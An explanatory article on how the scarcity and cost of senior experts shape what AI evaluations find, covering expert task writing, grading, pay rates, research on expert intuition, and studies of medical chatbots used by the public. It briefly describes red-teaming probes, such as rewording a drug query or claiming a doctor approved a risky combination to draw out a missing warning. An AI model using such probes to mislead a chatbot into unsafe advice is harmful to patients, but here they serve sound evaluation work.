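# How the scarcity of senior experts affects what AI evaluations find

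## How senior experts are used to test AI systems

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system questions or tasks and score its answers against a standard to learn what it can do and where it goes wrong. A program can do much of the checking for computer code, because the code either runs or does not. A treatment plan, legal brief or company valuation cannot be checked this way, so developers and researchers ask people who do that work for a living to judge it. They often most want senior experts, meaning professionals with long experience and high standing, such as specialist physicians, judges and company executives. Few such people exist, their time is expensive, and most are busy with patients, cases or companies. The faults an evaluation finds therefore depend partly on which experts take part, for how long and for what reward.

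### Four jobs, one example

Suppose a developer wants to test a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines, and the chatbot has a dangerous fault that nobody has noticed. A common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, strengthens the effect of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. The chatbot usually warns about the combination, but it tends to leave the warning out when the patient mentions warfarin only in passing.

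A physician who writes tasks for the evaluation might compose a message from a 74-year-old woman with a bladder infection. She has some antibiotic left over from last year, asks how many days she should take it, and mentions in passing that she takes warfarin for her heart rhythm. The physician also writes a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. An answer earns one point for naming the drug interaction and another for telling her to call her doctor before the first dose, and it loses points for simply giving her a schedule. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers, describes similar work in its listing *Physician (Generalist)*. Doctors provide a case from their own practice, with laboratory results and imaging, and the reference answer that a senior hospital doctor would give. Researchers can also collect questions from real practice. *Expert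 Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used 620, from physicians in 30 specialties.

Red teaming is the deliberate probing of an AI system to make it fail. A physician testing how a model handles drug interactions would try several messages. She might write "my blood thinner" instead of "warfarin", mention the drug ten messages before bringing up an antibiotic, or add that a cardiologist has already approved the combination. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes some campaigns with fixed topics and others in which outside experts explore as they like. Open-ended exploration is useful for finding faults that no one thought to list. For instance, red teamers working on OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes began to imitate the user's voice.

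Physicians may grade an AI system's answers by scoring each one against a rubric or by comparing two and picking the better one. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools*, physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written each answer. When two physicians judged the same pair, they agreed between 74% and 77% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging. Researchers call this inter-rater agreement, meaning how often or how strongly independent graders of the same answers agree. An AI model can also grade answers, usually with a rubric that experts wrote. Researchers call such a model an automated grader.

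Last, experts supply a human baseline, which is how well people perform on the same tasks. If the chatbot warns the woman in seven of ten attempts, it does worse than physicians who warn her every time but better than physicians who do so in six. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) had primary care physicians write management plans with ordinary reference works but no AI, and an automated grader scored the plans. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated replies from the company's GPT-5.5 Instant model above the physician-written ones.

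The result of comparing a model with physicians depends on who the physicians were. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, treat it as an open question whether the baseline should come from average or expert physicians, and from generalists or subspecialists. A model that beats a general practitioner on a question about warfarin may still do worse than a haematologist.

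### How a failure gets into the results

A chatbot can have a fault for months without it appearing in any evaluation. The fault appears in the results only if the test elicits it and the tester both recognises and reports it. If any of these steps fails, the results look the same as if the fault did not exist. The chance that a fault is reported is the product of the chances of each step succeeding.

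Whether an expert elicits a failure depends first on the failure rate, which is the share of answers in a specified kind of use that contain that failure. If a chatbot omits a needed warning in one of every 200 conversations about antibiotics, a physician who holds twenty such conversations in an hour will probably not see the omission. Finding a failure also depends on which situations the testers think to try. Three clinicians wrote the whole dataset for *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which spans more than 150 subdomains, about fifty per clinician. The researchers then altered the prompts adversarially to expose more failures. The altered prompts test more wordings, but each still starts from a situation that one of the three clinicians thought of.

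Larger networks have the same difficulty. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians across 26 specialties and 49 languages. There are 1,274 possible pairings of a specialty with a language, so if each physician covered a different one, about four fifths would have nobody. Many physicians speak several languages, and not every pairing needs a specialist. Still, the network could easily lack anyone able to trigger a fault that appears only when a patient asks a cardiology question in Tagalog.

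Suppose the chatbot omits the warning in front of a tester. The answer reads well, gives a sensible dose and reminds the woman to drink water. A cardiologist would probably notice the omission at once, while a dermatologist might not and a lay tester almost certainly would not. The recognition rate is the share of the failures a tester sees that the tester identifies as failures. Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging outputs correctly will take more knowledge as models grow more capable, which would leave fewer people able to tell when a model is wrong.

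When experts are scarce, researchers often have them review a smaller sample. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), a study of how models cope with misleading medical information in a prompt, had a review panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers, who averaged three years of experience after qualifying. To keep the work feasible, the researchers gave the panel 100 tasks with one model answer each, and the reviewers finished 89. Only five of those involved a corrupted threshold or reference value, and the five answers came from a pool shared by three models. The researchers left out the Chinese part of the benchmark because not all the reviewers read Chinese. A random sample is a sensible way to use limited hours, but no clinician in this review could notice errors in the answers outside it.

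Reporting a failure takes time that a busy expert may not have. OpenAI asks its red teamers to record the prompt, the output, the category, a level of risk and often the reasoning behind that level. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI*, physicians could revise their plans after seeing an AI recommendation. Some typed "no change" or a few words, and the researchers used fixed rules and an AI model to expand these notes into full plans. A short note about a failure is harder to expand this way, because the missing part is the expert's reason for thinking that something went wrong.

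Testers may have other reasons to keep quiet or report selectively. Ahmad and colleagues note that red teamers often have their own research interests or other stakes, and that early access to a model can give them an advantage in research or business. After a tester reports a finding to OpenAI, staff must still decide whether an existing policy covers it and, if none does, whether to write a new one.

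### What expert time costs

Most published pay figures mix two kinds of work, training and evaluation. In training, the developer uses the experts' answers and scores to adjust a model, while evaluation measures the model without changing it. The press often calls both training, which is an easy mistake because the expert may do exactly the same thing in either case. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg write of lawyers and doctors who grade AI models' answers, which could be either training or evaluation.

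Experts' work on training and testing can also overlap. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*, reports that Mercor's contractors grade AI work by rubrics so that models can learn from the grades, and that the company's benchmark, APEX, uses rubrics and tasks its contractors help create. The workers may not know which purpose their work serves. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who do this work, describes a writer who produced ideal answers and scoring criteria for Mercor without being told who the client was or what the project was for. The distinction matters for evaluation because a model trained on a test's questions and rubrics can do well on that test without being any better at the work.

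Advertised pay for lawyers varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, explicitly for training. Mercor's *Legal Expert (Train AI Models Part Time!)* offered employment lawyers $100 to $150 an hour to compare pairs of answers and write feedback for improving a model. Mercor's *Legal Expert*, an evaluation listing, offered $70 to $90 an hour to lawyers who would write benchmark tasks and rubrics, and asked for more years of practice than the training listing did. Evaluation does not always pay less, however. An older listing, Mercor's *Lawyers (T14)*, offered graduates of leading American law schools $100 to $150 an hour for a benchmarking project.

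Physicians earn somewhat more. Mercor advertised $150 an hour for doctors to score model outputs and flag failures that could endanger patients. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts*, which covers training as well as evaluation, lists $130 to $180 an hour for internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology. Mozibox's *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI* found that physicians reported receiving a median of $170 an hour across 34 jobs, with a range from $50 to $420. So few self-reported cases give only a rough idea of the market.

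Mercor offered bankers $90 to $110 an hour to write test tasks and rubrics. Its *Explore AI training roles for finance experts* lists $130 to $180 for investment banking and private equity, though that work may be either training or evaluation. Seniority does not reliably raise pay. Mercor's *Finance Expert (6+ Years of Experience)*, which sought "senior finance professionals" to evaluate and refine AI-generated analyses, paid $90 to $100.

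These rates are for qualified professionals more than for senior experts. The law listings require two or three years of practice, and Mercor's physician pool is open to doctors in their final year of specialist training. Several projects also call for 15 or 20 hours a week, which a department head or sitting judge could hardly give at any of these rates. Payment terms can also influence what testers look for.

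The recruiting firms have still grown quickly. Mercor's competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, about twice the figure Angelo gave in January. That is about $133 per contractor per day, roughly the pay for an hour of a physician's time, so the typical contractor is either working very little or earning far less than the advertised expert rates. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of figures obtained by The Information, reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products.

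Rates for similar work also vary widely between firms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertised rates, not actual payments. On 4 December 2026, it found that median offers in law, medicine and finance for jobs open to US residents ran from $24 an hour at one firm to $300 at another. Red teaming and AI safety work had a median of $90.

### Three views on how to use it

Even at ordinary rates, it is expensive to have experts review a small fraction of an AI system's responses. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, less than a thousandth of the number of health messages that ChatGPT handles in one week. If each review took ten minutes at $150 an hour, the reviews would cost $17.5 million.

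Some evaluators use senior experts directly and accept the cost, because they expect these experts to provoke and notice failures that other testers would miss. Other evaluators widen the pool of testers to ordinary users, junior professionals and people from more places, who can try far more of the situations in which a system might fail. Buckley and colleagues take a third approach, in which experts score a small number of answers and their judgement is then turned into an automated grader that can score the rest.

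## The case for using senior experts directly

Some errors, such as the missing warfarin warning, are apparent only to practitioners. A thousand testers who had never heard of the interaction would do no better than one, because they would all miss the error for the same reason.

Business advice can contain such errors too. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on European executive decisions, includes one model's answer to a question about a German grocery chain. The chief executive has to recommend one of three growth plans to the supervisory board. The model's memo calculates the company's debt limit correctly and gives sensible reasons for rejecting two of the plans. It recommends putting most of the investment budget into automation, online ordering and better store formats, but never mentions job losses. Employees normally elect half of the supervisory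 board in a German company of this size, so half of the memo's readers would probably check for job losses first. The expert who wrote the question listed eight points that a good memo should cover, including the political and reputational risk of cutting jobs. One grader credited the memo with two of them, and the other with one and a half.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe the same difference in medicine. A novice might judge an answer by its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it treats an urgent problem as urgent and separates established treatments from contested ones. They work at Forum AI, a company that builds automated graders from experts' judgements, so they have an interest in showing that expertise matters.

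Ahmad and colleagues expect that practitioners may become more necessary as models improve ("Increase in human sophistication"). They give no measurements, but OpenAI had already brought in scientists to help assess how well its o1 models developed protocols for biological experiments.

As models improve, laypeople will probably notice a smaller share of their errors, because developers hear mostly about the errors that people notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a thousand answers, and a layperson would notice 80 of them. If the developer corrects 70 of those 80 but only 5 of the other 20, the new model makes 25 errors, of which a layperson would notice 10. The model is much better, but the share of its errors that lay testers notice has fallen from 80% to 40%.

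### When experts' intuition can be trusted

This argument depends on practitioners being able to recognise a bad answer. Psychologists have long disagreed about how often they can. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses who made excellent judgements quickly, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which professionals' intuitions were often wrong. The two compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

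In their account, intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from earlier cases. Recognition is reliable only if the situation contains cues that regularly go with a particular outcome, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and eventually identified the cues. Some had never appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. This is a strong argument for letting experts judge answers themselves, because if asked for a rubric, these nurses would probably have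 left out the cues they were using.

Someone who picks individual shares cannot meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands.

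In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau's review found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, intelligence analysts and court judges. Physicians were on both lists because they did well at some tasks and badly at others.

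Kahneman and Klein think that medicine offers fairly reliable cues, but the feedback doctors get varies a great deal. An emergency physician who suspects a heart attack has blood results within hours. A general practitioner who overlooks a drug interaction with warfarin may never learn that the patient bled, because a hospital treated her. Evaluators also ask doctors about things they get little feedback on, such as how a frightened patient will understand a paragraph.

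A trial judge who believes a witness seldom finds out whether the witness was lying, and an appeal usually concerns the law more than the facts. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews experiments and field studies of judges and concludes that they rely heavily on intuition and that the demographic characteristics of judges and litigants affect decisions. Judges can still be good graders of some things, and *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) argues for assessing expertise task by task. A judge may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, but is an excellent source on whether a brief would persuade a court, because briefs are written to persuade judges.

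Executives fall somewhere in between. In an interview for McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, Klein said decisions about entering a market, buying a company or investing in research lack highly reliable cues, but have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth hearing. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence, and said experts do not know exactly where their expertise ends. The grocery chain memo was about one of these decisions, whether to expand into Italy.

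Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein, as well as Shanteau, when they call expert judgement irreplaceable in AI evaluation. They suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet the conditions for reliable expertise. Shanteau, however, listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the professionals who performed poorly. The theory supports using experts for particular tasks, so each task needs to be checked before anyone relies on expert judgement for it.

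It also covers only intuition. A grader usually has time to look things up, and a lawyer who checks whether a cited case exists needs no intuition. Experts' advantage also seems to depend on how much of the problem has already been laid out for them. In *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, Spence and Brucks (1997) gave experts and novices a complex and only partly structured problem. The experts consulted fewer pieces of information but chose more informative ones, and their judgements were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another. Their advantage shrank when the problem had more structure. A detailed rubric also adds structure, so experts probably help most where nobody has yet written a good one.

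### How experts compare with models in EuroExec

EuroExec is a large-scale example of the direct approach. The company Sovrano AI chose 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management by screening their CVs and interviewing them. The experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. A typical question was about 200 words long and concerned a particular European market. Each question's author also wrote a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer would cover, in effect a rubric for that question. Six models then answered every question without tools or further context.

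Two experts in the relevant field graded each answer independently, without knowing which model had written it. They marked each point on the checklist as met, partly met or missed. They also scored the answer from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and ranked all the answers to the question. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 for quality and covered at least 60% of the checklist. Grading six answers to one question took about five hours, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

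For 33 of the questions, the experts who wrote them also wrote what they considered an ideal answer. Two other experts graded each one blind alongside the models' answers. The expert answers solved the question 92.4% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the full set of questions.

| Who answered | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, 33 questions | Checklist covered, 33 questions | Quality score (1–5), 33 questions |
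|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert authors | – | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 |

The two headline figures come from different sets of questions. On the 33 questions that the experts also answered, Fable 5 solved only 39.4%, so the gap on the same questions is 53 percentage points instead of 35.5. Across the full set, the models did worst on reasoning and better on communication and local knowledge, which fits the worry that a polished answer can hide poor judgement.

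The comparison has a serious flaw, however. The people who wrote the expert answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew which points would earn credit, while the models did not. If this helped them, the experts' lead should be much larger on the checklist than on general quality, and it is. The experts covered 94.9% of the checklist points and Fable 5 covered 54.8%, but their quality scores were 4.33 and 4.04. Fable 5's average quality was far above the pass mark of 3, so its failures must have come mostly from the checklist.

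The rankings are better evidence for the experts. Graders put the expert answer first 74% of the time and Fable 5's first 9% of the time. With seven answers to rank, each would come first about 14% of the time by chance. But the graders could see the author's checklist, which may have influenced their preferences. They had also graded an average of about a hundred model answers each, and some could probably tell which answer a person had written.

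How much the flaw matters depends on what the checklists contain. The grocery question calls for a one-page memo, but its checklist includes investment costs for each of five years, broken down by component, and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy. These may be figures that an experienced executive knows any board would ask for, or just ones this author would have liked to see. Sovrano could have found out by asking a second group of experts to answer the questions without seeing the checklists. If they had also covered 90% of the points, the checklists would reflect a professional standard, but if they had covered 60%, much of the gap would come from the authors' inside knowledge.

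There are other reasons for some caution about the exact figures. Sovrano recruited the experts, ran the grading, wrote the paper and kept only questions on which a weaker model had done badly. Graders who ranked the same answers also agreed only modestly. The order of the models is more reliable. Arnal and colleagues calculate that about 100 questions, a quarter of the number they used, would normally have been enough to establish it.

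Arnal and colleagues also left an analysis of the kinds of failure to future work, so 4,000 hours of expert time produced scores and rankings but no account of what the models tend to get wrong. Newer models have come out since, and the researchers expect adding such models to become less and less feasible because the company loses access to the particular experts who did the grading.

### Whether experts notice errors

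Writing a better answer is a different skill from noticing what is wrong with someone else's. To measure how often someone notices errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to plant them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in *EduPanel* when they tested an automated grader for teaching videos.

Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They first scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw the automated grader's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had replaced some of the grader's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the changed scores.

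If a rating of 1 or 2 for agreement counts as catching an error, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. The catch rate rose from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point errors. The raters also objected to 10% of the scores that were roughly right.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is tolerable when errors are common. About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors, so roughly six in ten of the raters' objections were justified. If only one score in fifty had been wrong, raters with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have raised about eleven false alarms for every error they caught. An evaluator who relies on experts to find rare failures therefore needs a way to check their reports.

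Adding raters helps if they miss different errors. Two raters who each caught 44% of errors independently would together catch about 69%. But raters with similar knowledge tend to miss the same errors. The narration in one biology video said a cell copies its DNA during prophase I, a stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The copying actually happens before division begins. The automated grader flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

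That example could count against using experts, since a machine noticed what twelve of them had missed, but it could equally support using better-qualified ones. Dong and colleagues required only an undergraduate degree and teaching experience, and every rater judged all four subjects. A biologist would very likely have caught the mistake. The researchers also excluded planted errors that raters could identify only with specialist knowledge from outside the video, the kind for which evaluators most want senior experts. The 44% does not estimate how often a cardiologist would catch a dangerous answer about heart drugs, because the raters' task was to disagree with a number on a scale, and a false statement about a dose might be easier or harder to notice.

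Even among experts, the more skilled may not find more errors. *Don't overthink it*, a study of people looking for mistakes in business process diagrams, found that high-performing experts did not find errors more often than weaker ones, but were better at recognising diagrams that contained none. Such experts would be useful to an evaluator who wants few false alarms, but might add little to a search for failures.

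### Whether seniority marks better judgement

Evaluators usually have to choose judges by their CVs and reputations. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that some definitions of expertise rest on reputation and confidence, while others require superior performance that the person can reproduce. Evaluators who recruit by seniority assume that people with strong reputations and confidence also perform this well.

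*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested that assumption in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. They ranged from relative novices to people with 50 years of experience. After brief introductions, each privately rated how well they expected everyone, including themselves, to do on factual questions about their field. They then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew, discussed their estimates, and answered again.

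The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. In two workshops they based their ratings on little more than introductions of about a minute, yet their self-ratings still matched their colleagues' ratings well. In every workshop, people with more years of experience received higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor predictor of accuracy. The correlation between status and accuracy ranged from 0.47 in favour of high-status experts to 0.22 in favour of low-status experts, and none of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

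However, the workshops had only 13 to 25 people each. In a group of 20, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, and one group of that size fell just short. Pooling all six workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of just under 0.2 in favour of high-status experts, both before and after discussion, which also falls just short of significance. Higher-status experts may therefore have been slightly more accurate, but status would explain less than 4% of the differences in accuracy, so paying for senior experts would gain little.

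Supporters of senior experts can reply that everyone in these workshops had been invited for their training and experience, so the results are not evidence against experts as a group. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their field better than laypeople do. Supporters can also say that estimating an unpublished number is different from judging a treatment plan. Both points are fair and support using qualified people, but they give little reason to pay extra for the most distinguished experts.

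Later studies of estimation and forecasting point in a similar direction. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about managing natural resources. Neither age nor academic title made a clear difference to accuracy, though people who had published at least one report or paper judged their own uncertainty better. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* examined forecasts of which research findings would hold up, and detected no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience. Skill with numbers and knowledge of statistics were better predictors of accuracy. Working in the same specialty may not help either. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers did slightly worse on studies in their own area than on others, apparently because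 they were too optimistic about work in their own area, although the difference could have been due to chance.

Reviewing papers for a journal is somewhat like grading an AI system's answers. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 reviewers for a specialist medical journal, using editors' ratings of the quality of 2,856 reviews. Academic rank did not predict better reviews.

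A 2005 review by Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai covered 62 evaluations of how physicians' quality of care changes with years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced physicians performed worse on every outcome measured. In only one did they perform better on every outcome. Many of the evaluations measured knowledge or adherence to current standards of care, which change after a doctor finishes training. Most also compared older doctors with younger ones at a single point in time, so they cannot show that any individual doctor got worse.

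A doctor who is behind on guidelines could still be very good at noticing that a patient is in danger, but an evaluator who asks physicians whether an answer follows current practice is relying on knowledge that goes out of date. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* covers a task closer to grading, because the physicians had to judge a piece of text. Older physicians appraised the abstracts less well. Physicians who had led research projects were better at recognising exaggerated conclusions but tended to be too critical of sound abstracts.

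Experience can also be strongly associated with better practice. In *WHO Safe Surgery Checklist for Cesarean Section (CS) Delivery*, a survey of physicians in Rwanda, those with more than ten years in practice had 24 times the odds of following good practice compared with those with less than five years. Caesareans are frequent and their results soon become apparent, and Kahneman and Klein would expect experience to help under those conditions.

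Seniority is probably weakest as a guide to good judgement among executives. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that companies tend to promote lucky risk-takers, who then take their luck as proof of good instincts. Klein added that executives who reach the top are good at making others confident in their judgement, even when that judgement has little basis. In a panel of graders, such an executive could sway the others without being right more often.

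Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them. Evaluators could do this by giving candidates a few answers with known errors before hiring them. Only one of the 124 people who attended the six workshops refused to share their estimates, though a judge or hospital director might be less willing to take a test.

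## The case for testing with ordinary users and a wider range of people

Even a physician who catches every planted error can judge only the answers she sees, and those depend on who asked the question. A cardiologist testing a chatbot would mention the patient's age, the other drugs and how suddenly the pain began, because she knows these facts matter. She would ask a good follow-up question if the answer were vague, and if it listed three possible diagnoses, she would know which one to worry about. She might not realise how much she was helping the system. Models may also treat people who claim expertise differently. Supporters of wider testing conclude that experts seldom run into the failures that ordinary users meet every day.

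In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" into ChatGPT. It replied with possible causes, advice about sipping water and eating toast, a list of warning signs and, at the very end, four questions. If the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. But a patient who felt too ill to read to the end might follow the advice about toast and go to bed. A physician testing how ChatGPT handles ketoacidosis would probably have mentioned the diabetes and the missed injection in the first message, which would have given ChatGPT most of what it needed to make the diagnosis. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the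 final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

The same thing could happen outside medicine. EuroExec's expert-written questions describe each case in detail, but a chief executive using a chatbot between meetings might type a single line.

### The Oxford study

The best evidence for this view is a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on what the patient should do, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the patient should consider.

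The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose one of the five actions and name the conditions behind their choice. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

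| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. So about 26 points of the 60-point drop came from conversations in which the model never mentioned one. The other 34 points came from participants who had a relevant condition on their screen but left it out of their final answer. Command R+ was the weakest model with the full text but the strongest in conversation. That reversal may be chance, since the margins of error are about six points each way, but a developer who compared these models only on doctors' descriptions could easily pick the wrong one for the public.

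To find out why the models missed conditions, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others with the scenario about the bleed wrote almost the same message, describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other left out that detail, which hardly any doctor would have done, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room.

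Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than they would have by picking suggestions at random.

Tests without human users did not predict these problems. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. The researchers also had an AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

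The study's participants were not ill, however, and at £2.25 each they may have made less effort than a worried patient would. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was also much smaller, at roughly 12 points, for choosing the right action, which matters more than naming the condition. The trial compared members of the public using the chatbots with chatbots given complete scenarios written by doctors. It had no group of physicians using the chatbots, so it cannot show how much better a doctor would have done in conversation, or whether a doctor trying to write like a patient would have found the same failures.

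### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models, but several studies from 2026 address some of the same questions.

In July, Hua and colleagues tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripts written by physicians. Each script began with a vague, misspelled message and revealed the danger over the next few turns. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Once the patient mentioned skipping insulin or having a swollen calf, every model recognised the danger.

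A short instruction to ask questions first cut the 9 to zero, but it did not make the models ask the right questions. In a version where a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. The test used four scripts and ran each once per model, so it shows that the problem still exists but not how common it is. It also slightly weakens the case for ordinary users, because physicians wrote the scripts that exposed the failure, although they did so after the Oxford study and others had pointed to the problem.

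Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford study, told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that "people struggle to get useful advice" from AI that has the medical knowledge. Developers can apparently fix part of this by having the AI ask more questions. For *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of an AI agent, all built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user steer the conversation, and the other four kept asking questions. The researchers checked a sample of 517 conversations against diagnoses that users said they had received from a clinician, and counted the agent as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the right one. The four questioning versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led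 one. But this measures the agent's list and not what users concluded from it, so they may still misinterpret good advice, which was the other half of the problem in the Oxford study.

What patients leave out also seems to matter more than how they phrase the rest. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI's health tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test forced the tool to answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions.

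They gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When they rewrote the cases in a patient's voice without dropping any facts and let the models answer freely, accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 78.7%. In their earlier experiment with different cases, patient-style messages had raised accuracy by 6.4 points. Everyday language does little harm to accuracy as long as it includes all the facts.

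The earlier experiment also suggests that a test designed by experts can produce failures that ordinary users would never encounter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered answer.

### Public red teaming

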